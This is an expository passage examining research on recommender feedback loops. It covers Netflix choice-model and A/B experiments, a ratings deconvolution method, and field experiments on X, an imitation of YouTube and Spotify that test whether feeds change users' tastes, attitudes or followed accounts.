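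If the account is nevertheless right, the system became better at predicting what people would watch at three in the morning. Luo and colleagues describe this as a better match to users' latent preferences, but the platform had run the campaign because it considered such viewing unhealthy. The experiment measured time spent on the app, and we can't infer from an increase whether users were glad they had stayed up.

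### Removing the loop from a table of ratings

If an operator can't run experiments, it might still hope to repair the data afterwards. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, claim that an analyst can recover people's intrinsic preferences, up to a scaling factor, from one snapshot of the ratings. The method needs no dates and no record of what the system recommended. It starts from this equation:

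observed ratings = true ratings + H ∘ (observed ratings × S)

S is a table of how similar the items are to each other, so the product in brackets predicts a user's rating of one item from her ratings of similar ones. H contains a 1 wherever the user followed a recommendation and agreed with it, and a 0 elsewhere, and the symbol ∘ means that the two tables are multiplied entry by entry. Nobody knows H, and without further assumptions any rating could be either genuine or a product of the system. Sinha and colleagues make five:

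1. The recommender works through similarities between items, as in the equation, and does so over many rounds.
2. A probability of acceptance can stand in for the unknown H.
3. Recommendations leave each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, roughly unchanged.
4. The influence of successive rounds shrinks by a constant factor α, between 0 and 1.
5. The true ratings are scaled so that the sum of all these rounds stays finite.

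The rest is algebra. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits a table of ratings into patterns, each with a strength. One pattern might be that people who like one action film tend to like the others. Under the five assumptions the loop leaves the patterns as they are and only changes their strengths, turning a true strength t into an observed strength s:

s = t / (1 − αt²)

The analyst solves this for t:

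t = (−1 + √(1 + 4αs²)) / (2αs)

For example, if α is 1, true strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 become observed strengths of about 4.74 and 0.10. The ratio between them grows from 9:1 to 47:1 because the loop amplifies strong patterns far more than weak ones. The second formula restores the original strengths exactly.

To do so, however, the analyst has to know α, and she can't determine it from the snapshot. If she assumes α is 0.1, the same observed strengths give a ratio of about 23 to 1. Both answers fit the data perfectly, as with taste and bonus for the heist film. Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 for all their real datasets because that value separates the recovered ratings from the observed ones most sharply. That choice makes sense for detecting a recommender's influence, but it isn't an estimate of how strong the influence was.

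The method detects recommender influence fairly well. In simulated data it picked out recommended items, although the simulated recommender also relied on similarities between items. In real data, Sinha and colleagues found signs of influence in 4% to 5% of ratings from Jester, a collection of joke ratings gathered without a recommender, and in 27% of ratings from Netflix. In an experiment with a music site, the share was 11% when listeners couldn't see how often others had downloaded a song and 15% when they could. These comparisons suggest that the score responds to feedback, but they don't test whether the recovered preferences are accurate, because nobody knows how the users would have rated items without that feedback.

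The assumptions are least likely to hold where the feedback loop is strongest. Sinha and colleagues say that the last three limit the recommender's effects, so that the model suits a short period or a service where true tastes dominate. A recommender that has steered choices for years may meet neither condition. On MovieLens, the share of affected ratings was 28% in the smallest of three datasets and 38% in the largest, a difference that Sinha and colleagues attribute to effects building up over time. The equation also leaves out promotion that doesn't follow from past ratings, such as a boost for celebrities' sleep reminders. It treats the true ratings as fixed, so it can't account for a recommender that changes what people like. Even these "true" ratings include the influence of advertisements and friends.

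A strong shared taste can also look like a recommender's effect. Indian films tended to score high in the Netflix data, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that immigrants used the recommender to find films from their home country. But those viewers might have loved the same films without any recommendations, and their ratings would still have formed a strong pattern. Beer and wine ratings scored higher than food ratings, which surprised the researchers. They guess that reviewers were responding to common features such as a wine's age or a beer's alcohol content. If so, the method counted a real preference as a product of the feedback loop.

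## How Netflix researchers separated taste from recommendation

Netflix has better data for this problem than a table of ratings, because it knows what it put on each viewer's home page and can change the page at random for millions of people. Zielnicki and colleagues used both advantages to estimate how much of what people watch reflects their taste and how much comes from the recommendation bonus.

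### Estimating the bonus

Their choice model extends the simple formula given earlier to two million American viewers and about 7,000 titles. In the model, each viewer watches one title or nothing each day. If she actually watches several, the researchers pick one at random. As in matrix factorisation, a title's utility depends on how well its list of numbers matches hers, but the model recalculates her list each day from a weighted combination of the lists of the titles she has watched. If a title is recommended, its bonus is added to its utility.

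In the earlier heist film example, the analyst couldn't separate taste from bonus because the system promoted the film every time it showed it. But Netflix's recommender explores partly at random to learn, so two viewers with the same history can get different pages.

Suppose 1,000 viewers have the same history, and exploration puts the heist film on the pages of 500 of them. Of those 500, 30 watch the film that day and 300 watch nothing. Of the other 500, who would have to search for the film, 10 watch it and 300 watch nothing. The odds of watching the film rather than nothing are 1 to 10 in the first group and 1 to 30 in the second. If the groups have the same tastes, the threefold difference comes from the bonus, which is ln 3, or about 1.1.

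This comparison is fair only if the analyst has accounted for all the information the recommender used to choose who would get the film. Zielnicki and colleagues assume that they have, and treat the remaining differences between pages as unrelated to taste. But their model uses only viewing histories. If Netflix's system used other information to find keen viewers, the estimated bonus would include some of the effect of their taste. Any such error is probably small, because the researchers got similar bonuses when they estimated the model on data from an experiment that changed pages at random.

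### Testing the model on randomly altered pages

The experiment lasted five weeks and had eight treatment groups of about a million users each. Netflix chose a category for each group, such as unscripted shows, and replaced a random selection of other titles on the group's pages with titles from that category.

The replaced titles lost viewers, some of whom moved to other titles while others watched nothing. A title's diversion ratio is the share of the lost viewing that moves to it. For example, if the replaced titles lose 1,000 plays and 50 of those move to a dating show, the show's diversion ratio is 5%.

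Zielnicki and colleagues fitted their model to a control group with unaltered pages, simulated the same replacements, and compared the predicted diversion ratios with the measured ones. The predictions accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the measured ratios (R² = 0.73, correlation = 0.86). Some of the remaining error may come from the simulated pages. The researchers couldn't check which titles the real recommender would have swapped, so they built a second model to imitate it.

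This is a strong test of whether the model can predict what people will watch when their pages change. If its estimates of taste had included the effect of promotion, it would have predicted that viewers would keep watching titles they had watched mainly because of their position. But the experiment changed only current pages, and all the groups had used Netflix's ordinary recommender before it began, so the test can't show whether their tastes are independent of that recommender.

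### Why exposure explains so little of the gap

According to the model, recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that she watches it. But Netflix recommends each title to people it expects to like it, so the log may reflect their tastes as well as Netflix's decisions.

Zielnicki and colleagues therefore compare two probabilities for each title. One is the chance that a targeted user, meaning someone to whom Netflix actually recommended the title, watches it with the recommendation. The other is the chance that an average user watches it without one. They split the gap between these probabilities into three parts:

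- Selection, at 51.3% of the gap, is how much more likely targeted users are than average users to watch the title when Netflix doesn't recommend it.
- Exposure, at 6.8%, is how much a recommendation raises an average user's chance of watching the title.
- Targeting, at 41.9%, is how much more a recommendation raises a targeted user's chance than an average user's.

The table applies these shares to an imaginary title that 10 in 10,000 average users would watch on a given day without a recommendation.

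| Viewers per 10,000 | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average users | 10 | 30 |
| Targeted users | 161 | 304 |

The full gap is 304 − 10 = 294 viewers. Selection accounts for 161 − 10 = 151 of them. Exposure accounts for only 30 − 10 = 20, because although the model estimates that it triples viewing among average users, it does so from a low base. A recommendation adds 304 − 161 = 143 viewers among targeted users, 123 more than among average users, and targeting accounts for that difference.

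Zielnicki and colleagues add selection and targeting together and credit 93% of the gap to Netflix's ability to find the right users. This is a fair measure of the recommender's skill, but the remaining 7% isn't the share of viewing that recommendations cause. In the example, 143 of the 304 targeted viewers, or 47%, wouldn't have watched the title without the recommendation. Treating all 304 plays as unprompted choices would overstate these viewers' demand by almost 90%.

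The targeting figure also depends on the assumption that each title's bonus is the same for every user, so the model can't represent someone who trusts Netflix's suggestions more than other people do. Targeted users respond more strongly in the model mainly because the same bonus adds more percentage points to a chance that is already higher. For example, a bonus that doubles the odds raises a 0.1% chance to 0.2% and a 2% chance to 3.9%. If Netflix has also learned which people are easily persuaded, the model will count some of their persuadability as taste.

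A different recommender would produce different shares. In simulations, exposure dominates when Netflix recommends titles at random, and it is nearly as large as each of the other two parts under matrix factorisation. The 6.8% therefore reflects how well the current system chooses its audience rather than a constant of human behaviour.

### What worse recommendations would cost

The researchers also used the model to estimate how viewing would change if Netflix replaced its recommender. They estimated that the chance of a user watching anything on a given day would fall by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 4% with matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used about a decade earlier.

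These figures are hard to explain if people simply watch whatever the page promotes, because random titles would then do about as well as chosen ones. Showing everyone the hits would recover only a quarter of the loss from random recommendations, while matrix factorisation would recover three quarters. Most of the benefit therefore comes from treating viewers differently, which works only if the differences the system detects are related to what people will watch.

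The estimates also show why a recommendation doesn't necessarily cause the viewing that starts from it. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) attribute about 80% of the hours people spend watching Netflix to recommendations, a share they take partly from a 2015 paper. Yet their model implies that people would still watch something on 84% as many days if the recommendations were random. Many viewers who start from a recommendation would otherwise have searched for a title or picked another from the page.

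The 16% is probably too low, as Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge, because people would stop trusting a page of random titles, which would shrink the bonus. The 4% might be too high as an estimate of ten years' progress, because the researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation.

Popular titles would also get a larger share of viewing under the older methods. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, would rise by 42.5% with popularity-based recommendations and by 37.5% with matrix factorisation. Random recommendations would lower it by only 2.5%, so the current system spreads viewing almost as widely as random recommendations would. This fits the earlier finding that popularity bias depends on the algorithm.

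### When the bonus reverses a ranking

Even a recommender that usually finds the right audience can cause the wrong title to be logged when a viewer's choice is close. Aridor, Chou and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that has a niche title, a moderately popular one and a hit. The recommender tries to identify each viewer's best title and recommends the hit when it has too little data.

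A viewer might have a true utility of 1.0 for M, 0.6 for S and 0 for watching nothing. Without recommendations, she watches M. If Netflix recommends S and the bonus is 0.5, the pull of S rises to 1.1 and she watches that instead. The log records S, and an engineer who treats the log as ground truth will conclude that she prefers S to M. If Netflix recommends M, the log shows the right order but overstates her preference, because the gap in pull is 0.9 and the gap in utility is 0.4.

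The bonus can reverse a ranking only when the true gap in utility is smaller than the bonus. If the viewer's utility for M were 1.2, she would watch M even with S at the top of the page. She therefore always loses less utility from a reversal than the size of the bonus, and in this case she loses 0.4. This limits the harm from one evening's viewing, but a catalogue of thousands of titles contains many pairs with similar utilities. If the operator retrains on the uncorrected log, the system will also be more likely to recommend S to her again.

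A recommendation can also persuade someone to watch when she would rather have done something else. If the viewer's utility for M is −0.3, she won't watch it without a recommendation, but the bonus raises its pull to 0.2 and she does. In this model, better recommendations increase viewing only in this way, because a viewer whose best title is worth more than zero to her will watch something however well the recommender picks. Better recommendations may only change which title she watches to a better one.

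Aridor, Chou and colleagues interpret the bonus as saving the viewer search effort, so they don't conclude that every extra play makes her worse off, as a literal reading would imply. A film might not be worth ten minutes of searching through menus but still be worth watching when it is at the top of the page. In that case, the bonus benefits the viewer, even though it distorts an estimate of how much she likes the film.

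### Recommendations as information about titles

The bonus can also come from something that the viewer has learned. In the model from *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* mentioned earlier, recommendations change people's beliefs about items but not their tastes. People weigh how much they expect to enjoy an item against how unsure they are:

value of choosing an item = expected enjoyment − ½ × aversion to risk × variance

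Suppose a viewer expects a film to be worth 0.5, with a variance of 1 and a risk aversion of 1. After a deduction of 0.5 for risk, she values choosing it at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as watching nothing. A recommendation makes her more certain of her estimate, reducing the variance to 0.4. The deduction falls to 0.2, so the value of choosing the film rises to 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. An analyst would measure a bonus of 0.3 from the recommendation, although neither her taste nor her expectation has changed.

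In the case of M and S, 0.6 may have been only the viewer's guess at what she would get from S, and the recommendation may have correctly raised that guess to 1.1. If so, S was the better choice, and what she chose with the recommendation is better evidence of her taste than what she would have chosen without it. The log would be the same if the recommendation had misled her.

Beliefs also explain why an accurate recommendation can have almost no effect. Someone who loved *John Wick* already expects to like the sequel and may watch it unprompted, in which case her play would count towards selection in the Netflix decomposition. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* proposes judging a recommendation by how much it improves on what the user would have chosen alone.

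In simulations of this model, with 200 items and 20 choices per user, recommendations increased users' enjoyment of their choices. This is expected, because the simulated recommender has accurate information about how good each item is for people in general and shares it truthfully. A real platform may have less information, and may have reasons to promote a title that have nothing to do with the viewer.

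Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, used MovieLens, a film-rating site that neither streams films nor sells anything, to look for the effect of information. For each of about 1,000 users, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three groups of equal predicted quality. The site's top picks came only from the first group. In surveys, users saw only the titles and posters of films from the first and second groups and said how they expected to rate them. The third group served as a control. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of seeing that a film exists.

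Over six months, users watched about 1.2% of the control films. Seeing a film in the survey raised that share by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured viewing. A recommendation raised it by a further 1.3 to 1.8 points, so recommendations did more than bring films to people's attention.

The evidence that recommendations worked by changing beliefs is weaker. On average, a recommendation had no detectable effect on users' uncertainty about a film, or on how far their expected rating was from the site's prediction. Both fell slightly when users had been unsure beforehand. For the most uncertain users, the estimates imply that uncertainty fell by only 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers point out that their test is conservative, because it leaves out users whom a recommendation had already convinced to watch the film.

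Recommending a film also made users more likely to look for information about it themselves, raising the chance that they visited its details page by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2024), a revised version of the paper, concludes that information matters more than attention, especially for less experienced users.

Netflix's bonus probably reflects some information too. Zielnicki and colleagues tried a version of their model in which recommendations only bring titles to people's attention, and it predicted the results of their experiment less well. But they didn't ask viewers what they expected from titles they hadn't seen, so they can't say how much of the bonus comes from information and how much from convenience or prominence. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes how to collect such expectations so that an analyst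 can predict them for the whole catalogue.

Subtracting the estimated bonus makes sense if an engineer wants to learn what viewers would have chosen unprompted. But if the bonus is mostly accurate information, subtracting it gives the choices viewers would have made without that information.

### Sixty days of better recommendations

The other Netflix study depends less on a model of choice. From February to April 2025, Netflix ran an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers. The control group kept the recommendation algorithms from before the experiment, while everyone else received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements included new ways of training the ranking models and different weights for signals such as time watched and thumbs-up ratings. Netflix did not design any of them to promote titles of a particular level of popularity.

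Aridor, Chou and colleagues divided the catalogue into hits (the top 5% of titles by plays), niche titles (the bottom half) and moderately popular titles in between. The newer algorithms recommended fewer hits, more moderately popular titles and about as many niche ones, which led to the shift in viewing mentioned earlier. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays.

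People also spent 0.37% more hours watching, tried 1.2% more titles and played something on 0.21% more days. Plays per visit rose by 0.47%. These changes are small, but they come from about two months of routine work. The increase in days with a play is about 5% of the gain that Zielnicki and colleagues attribute to the last decade's improvements.

Viewing increased when Netflix replaced hits with less popular titles, which wouldn't have happened if placement alone determined what people watch. If the new titles had suited viewers worse than the hits did, viewing would probably have fallen. The increase suggests that Netflix had become better at identifying who would want which moderately popular title. Part of the result is unsurprising, since Netflix had tested each change individually before measuring their combined effect. But the shift towards moderately popular titles wasn't a goal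 of the changes, so it's harder to explain as something the engineers had built in.

It's less clear whether people liked what they watched any better. They gave 0.57% more positive ratings, and they watched at least 15 minutes of 1.3% more titles on the first day (the figure was the same for 30 and 45 minutes). But these totals could rise simply because people started more titles. As a share of titles played, positive ratings and titles watched for at least 30 minutes both fell slightly, while titles watched for at least 15 or 45 minutes didn't change detectably.

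The average could fall slightly even if the recommendations improved, because better recommendations can prompt extra plays and, in both groups, the more titles people played, the less they tended to like each additional one. Aridor, Chou and colleagues tried to account for this by calculating the best and worst cases for the extra plays, but the range was too wide to show whether match quality had improved or declined. They conclude that people found more titles they liked and that the average title was about as good as before.

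Together, the two Netflix papers are the strongest evidence that recommenders track real differences in taste. One model correctly predicted most of the variation in how viewers responded to pages that Netflix had altered at random. The 60-day experiment showed that viewers watched more when Netflix distinguished between them more finely, even with fewer hits on the page. Neither result is likely if viewers mainly choose whatever is promoted to them.

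### What the viewing histories leave open

All the researchers on both papers had ties to Netflix. Five of the first paper's six authors were employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor. The second paper's six authors were all employees during the project. Netflix has an interest in showing that its system serves its customers' tastes, and the first paper keeps confidential its estimates of how much viewing particular titles add. But the second paper reports the fall in the share of positive ratings, which doesn't flatter the company.

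The papers also contain little about how much viewers benefit. Zielnicki and colleagues avoid precise claims about this because their bonus could reflect several mechanisms that affect welfare differently. The viewer who chose S might have lost 0.4, saved herself a search or discovered a better film. All three are compatible with the same estimated bonus and the same increase in engagement.

A more basic difficulty is that the model estimates taste from viewing histories that earlier recommendations helped to create. It doesn't distinguish a title that someone searched for from one she played because it was at the top of the page. If two viewers like baking shows and crime dramas equally, but Netflix promotes baking to one and crime to the other, their histories will differ after a year, and the model will probably estimate different tastes for them. When the first viewer plays another baking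 show without a recommendation, that play counts towards selection, even though an old promotion started the habit.

The model has some protection against this error. It learns how well a history predicts the next choice after allowing for the current bonus, so if watching promoted titles usually doesn't help predict later choices, it can learn to give such histories less weight. Zielnicki and colleagues also built a version that describes titles mainly by tags people had assigned, instead of learning the descriptions from who watched what. It predicted the diversion ratios nearly as well, with an R² of 0.65. The similarities the model finds between titles therefore don't come only from Netflix's past recommendations, though its estimate of each viewer's taste still comes from her history.

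If a year of baking shows has given the first viewer a taste for them, the model is right about what she likes now, but that taste isn't independent of the recommender. The experiments can't show how common such cases are. One lasted five weeks and the other 60 days, and Netflix randomly assigned people to groups only after its ordinary recommendations had shaped their histories.

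## Whether a feed leaves lasting changes in its users

The Netflix experiments couldn't show whether a recommender has changed what people like. To find that out, researchers have to look for differences in the people, not only in what they click.

### What would count as a change in the person

Suppose a streaming service randomly assigns half its new subscribers to a page full of baking shows and the other half to a page with few. After six months, the first group watches more baking shows. Random assignment makes it unlikely that this group liked baking more to begin with. But its members still have more baking shows in front of them, so the extra viewing might stop as soon as the page changes.

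The service could then switch everyone to its ordinary page. Any remaining difference between the groups would be better evidence of a change in taste, but it could still have other causes. A user who saved six baking shows to a watchlist would still have the list. The recommender would also keep suggesting baking shows because her history includes six months of them, much as the Chinese video platform apparently kept recommending related videos after it stopped boosting the sleep reminders. To isolate taste, the service would have to show both groups identical pages, without saved lists or personalisation, and repeat the test months later.

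Researchers can also gather evidence from outside the feed by asking people what they think. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, divide the feedback loop into what users think, what they engage with and what the system shows them. They argue that researchers must measure thoughts separately from behaviour, because people don't necessarily agree with what they click on. They find some evidence for each link in the loop, but the effects tend to be small and the studies they review measure them in incompatible ways.

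A lasting change in a user is a preference shift in the strict sense only if it is a change in taste, the u in the earlier formula. Changes in attitudes, habits or followed accounts don't count. An attitude is a view on some question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, although someone whose attitudes change will often come to like different posts. A habit is something a person does repeatedly, such as opening an app at bedtime. A followed account is a setting on the service that stays until the user removes it.

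Three large experiments each meet part of this test. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues changed the feeds of people on the social network X (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Liu, Hu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). Holtz, Carterette and colleagues changed the podcasts that Spotify recommended (*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, 2020).

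| | X | Imitation of YouTube | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,965 | 8,883 | 852,937 |
| Length of exposure | About 7 weeks | About 23 minutes | 2 weeks |
| Attitudes | Survey at the end | Survey straight after viewing | Not measured |
| Followed accounts | Collected once, at the end | Not measured | Podcasts followed |
| Habits | Self-reported use of X | Not measured | Listening, including 11 weeks afterwards |
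| Tastes | Not measured | Choices from balanced menus after one video | Only indirectly, through listening elsewhere in the app |

### Seven weeks on X

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow. Because users could switch feeds themselves, Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without the company's help.

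The study recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either chronological or algorithmic, from July until a second survey in late August or September. Of those who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for some people and one that switched it off for others. About 85% said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

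Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' political opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Switching didn't change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

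Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on opinions. The same index moved 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The reported p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, which is small enough that the study would very probably have detected it if seven weeks without the algorithm had reversed the effect of seven weeks with it.

Philine Widmer, one of the four researchers, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that they had expected some effect on attitudes, but not one so clearly in one direction.

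To see what the algorithm changed, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common. The algorithm also favoured entertainment and posts with many likes, so it changed more than the feed's political balance.

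### Accounts that outlast the feed

Gauthier and colleagues think the opinions persisted partly because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. After the second survey, the researchers collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed, using usernames the participants had shared. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations), and conservative activists in particular (by 0.18). They were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. This comparison includes only 556 people.

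Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, those who left it followed conservative accounts about as much as those who stayed (a difference of 0.007 standard deviations). So people don't seem to have unfollowed those accounts after leaving the feed.

The extension also recorded each person's chronological feed, even if they were using the algorithmic one. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had never switched. The margin of error is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, but the researchers found no such difference before the experiment. If those users had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have been more conservative than when they left it.

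Nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again during the study. The people who switched it on were still using it when they answered the survey, and the people who switched it off had started using it before the study began. To show directly that a change outlasts its cause, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for a random group, switch it off again and keep surveying them. Gauthier and colleagues instead combine results from two groups who had already chosen different feeds. Users of the chronological feed were older and better educated, for example. The pattern remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that people who make the effort to choose a chronological feed may react differently for reasons no survey recorded.

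If the follows do persist, they will be hard to attribute to the algorithm. Suppose a user comes across an activist's post in the algorithmic feed and follows him. She later switches to the chronological feed, where his posts keep appearing because she follows him, and she likes several of them. The old recommendation still affects what she sees every day, but there is no new recommendation for an engineer to correct for. In the log, her likes will look like excellent evidence of her own preference, because she chose the account, turned off the algorithm and still engages with the posts.

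Her taste may not have changed at all. She might have enjoyed the activist's posts just as much a year earlier if she had known about him. But she would probably have enjoyed many other accounts as much, and the algorithm determined which ones she came across. Which accounts she follows therefore depends on the recommender, even if her taste doesn't.

This also makes the chronological feed a poor baseline for what users would see without the algorithm, although researchers often use it as one. For someone who has spent years on the algorithmic feed, the chronological feed includes accounts that the algorithm introduced, so an experiment that only switches the algorithm off will underestimate its effect. Gauthier and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why, in a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one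 had no detectable effect on political attitudes. They note that experiments in which people stopped using Facebook, and so lost contact with the accounts they followed, have found some political effects. The explanation fits both results, but so would a real difference between the platforms, and nobody has reported switching Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never had it.

### Twenty-three minutes on an imitation of YouTube

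Liu and colleagues controlled the recommendations much more tightly, but for a much shorter time. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage on a site that looked like YouTube. After each video, they chose the next from four of YouTube's real recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. The balanced version of the site offered two videos from each side of the debate. The slanted version offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other. People with liberal or conservative views started with a video they were likely to agree with, while moderates started with a random one.

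Compared with balanced menus, the slanted menus lowered the share of liberal videos among conservatives' choices by 12 percentage points and raised it among liberals' choices by 6 points. Someone clicking at random would have shown much the same pattern. If she starts with a liberal video, the first slanted menu gives her a 75% chance of picking another. Picking a conservative video makes the next menu favor conservative ones, so her overall chance of choosing a liberal video falls to 62.5% on the second choice, then to about 56% and 53%. The average over four choices is about 62%, or 12 points more than the 50% she would get from balanced menus.

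In every condition, participants favoured their own side by 4 to 5 points more than chance would predict, but the menu alone could explain the whole difference between the slanted and balanced versions. A log that recorded only plays would make the slanted group's partisan tastes look stronger.

One result for moderates comes close to the identical-page test. With slanted menus, the first video changed what the site offered next, and those who started with a conservative video went on to choose far fewer liberal videos than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced menus, which always had two videos from each side, the first video had no detectable effect on what they chose. But one video is very little exposure, and a choice made a few minutes later can't show how tastes develop over months.

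Liu and colleagues measured attitudes with five to eight questions, averaged into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Participants answered about a week before the session and again straight after it. Across the three experiments, only two of the twelve comparisons between slanted and balanced menus showed a significant effect on attitudes. Both came from the YouGov sample on the minimum wage, where the slanted version made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. On five-point questions, a shift of 0.05 would result if one person in five moved one step in the conservative direction on every question.

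The fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, tested the "rabbit hole" idea that recommendations draw people in by becoming more and more extreme. The researchers assigned each participant a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. They found no difference in attitudes between the two groups. They had to build the escalating sequences themselves because YouTube's real recommendations on these topics didn't become more extreme from one video to the next.

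The experiments could have detected fairly small effects, so these null results are evidence against the claim that a single session of one-sided recommendations substantially changes ordinary viewers' views on these two issues. The first three experiments had an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. They also found that the side taken by the first video influenced moderates who then saw slanted menus.

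The studies provide much less evidence about rare cases. If one viewer in a hundred moved from one end of the scale to the other and nobody else moved, the average would shift by only 0.01, which none of the studies could reliably detect. The site also didn't adapt to anyone's viewing history, whereas the real YouTube does. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of use. Because they didn't survey anyone again later, even a large effect on attitudes wouldn't have shown a lasting change.

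The X and YouTube results conflict less than they seem to. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks. If the index used by Liu and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.25, the same shift would be 0.03 on that index, about the smallest effect their experiments could detect. The imitation site also had no accounts to follow and no second visit, so it left out the mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues think matters most.

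Longer exposure doesn't always change opinions, either. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Haroon and co-authors with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news could change what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The kind of content may matter as much as the length of exposure. In another experiment on X, published in 2025, researchers moved posts hostile to the other party up or down in people's feeds, which changed how people felt about that party. A commentator for Science Media Centre Spain cautions that the experiment took place in the most heated phase of the 2024 election and measured only short-term effects.

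### Listening beyond the recommended podcasts

The Spotify experiment bears more directly on taste, because it measured what people listened to elsewhere in the app and after the experiment ended. In April 2019, Spotify added a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" to the home page of subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For a random group, a model chose ten podcasts based on the music each person listened to. The rest saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. The shelf disappeared once someone played or followed any podcast.

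Personalisation increased the number of podcasts people played from the home page by 56%. It also increased the number they played from other parts of the app, such as search and their own library, by 10%, although both groups had the same access to those parts. Outside the home page, the personalised group also listened to a slightly narrower range of categories. Holtz and colleagues conclude that recommendations may affect what people seek out for themselves, and perhaps their preferences. They mention a similar finding from a news site, where personalising one part of the site narrowed what people read in the rest.

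A simpler explanation for the extra listening is that people who discover a podcast on the shelf often go back for the next episode through search or their library. The published averages suggest that this happened. In the control group, people played 36 podcasts per 1,000 users from the home page and 53 from elsewhere, but 77 in total. The two parts probably add up to more than the total because some people played the same podcast from both places. If so, the overlap was 12 podcasts per 1,000 users in the control group and about 16 in the personalised group. That increase of about 4 could account for most of the rise in listening outside the home page, which was about 6 podcasts per 1,000 users.

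The narrower range of categories is inconclusive evidence. Holtz and colleagues could calculate the range only for people who had played at least one podcast outside the home page, and personalisation had increased the number of such people by about 13%. The two groups of listeners therefore contained different kinds of people, and the additional listeners may have had narrower interests or just sampled fewer podcasts.

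Holtz and colleagues followed both groups until mid-July, after the experiment had ended. The differences in how much and how widely people listened shrank quickly, and some disappeared, both on the home page and elsewhere. The same happened to the difference in how many new podcasts people followed. The researchers infer that a short period of personalised recommendations had no lasting effect on listening. If two weeks of personalisation had given people a new taste, such as for true crime, they could have kept satisfying it through search.

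Spotify's changes to the shelf complicate the later part of this comparison. It removed the shelf for a while and then, in late May, introduced the personalised version for everyone, in a less prominent place. The control group then received the same kind of recommendations, so the two groups might have converged because the control group caught up. That can't explain any convergence earlier in May. But the experiment may have had little effect that could last, because even the personalised group played only about one podcast for every ten users while it ran. Most of them saw a shelf of podcasts for two weeks without playing any, which is hardly enough to show what years of listening to recommended podcasts would do to someone's taste.

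## A proposal to predict and penalise changes in preference

Rather than run experiments, some researchers assume a rule for how tastes respond to recommendations and work out what a recommender would do to people whose tastes followed that rule. The results depend on the rule, but they show how a recommender could change people's tastes without anyone intending it, and what an engineer might do to prevent that.

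### Tastes that follow the recommendations

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule that Hązła and co-authors proposed for studying polarised opinions. As in matrix factorisation, a user's liking for an item is the score from multiplying their two lists of numbers. In this model the squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, so liking runs from −1 to 1. If p is the user's list and q is the item's, her tastes after seeing the item are:

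new p = p + η × (her liking for the item) × q, rescaled so that its squares add up to 1

The user's tastes move towards a recommended item if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it. The constant η sets how impressionable she is.

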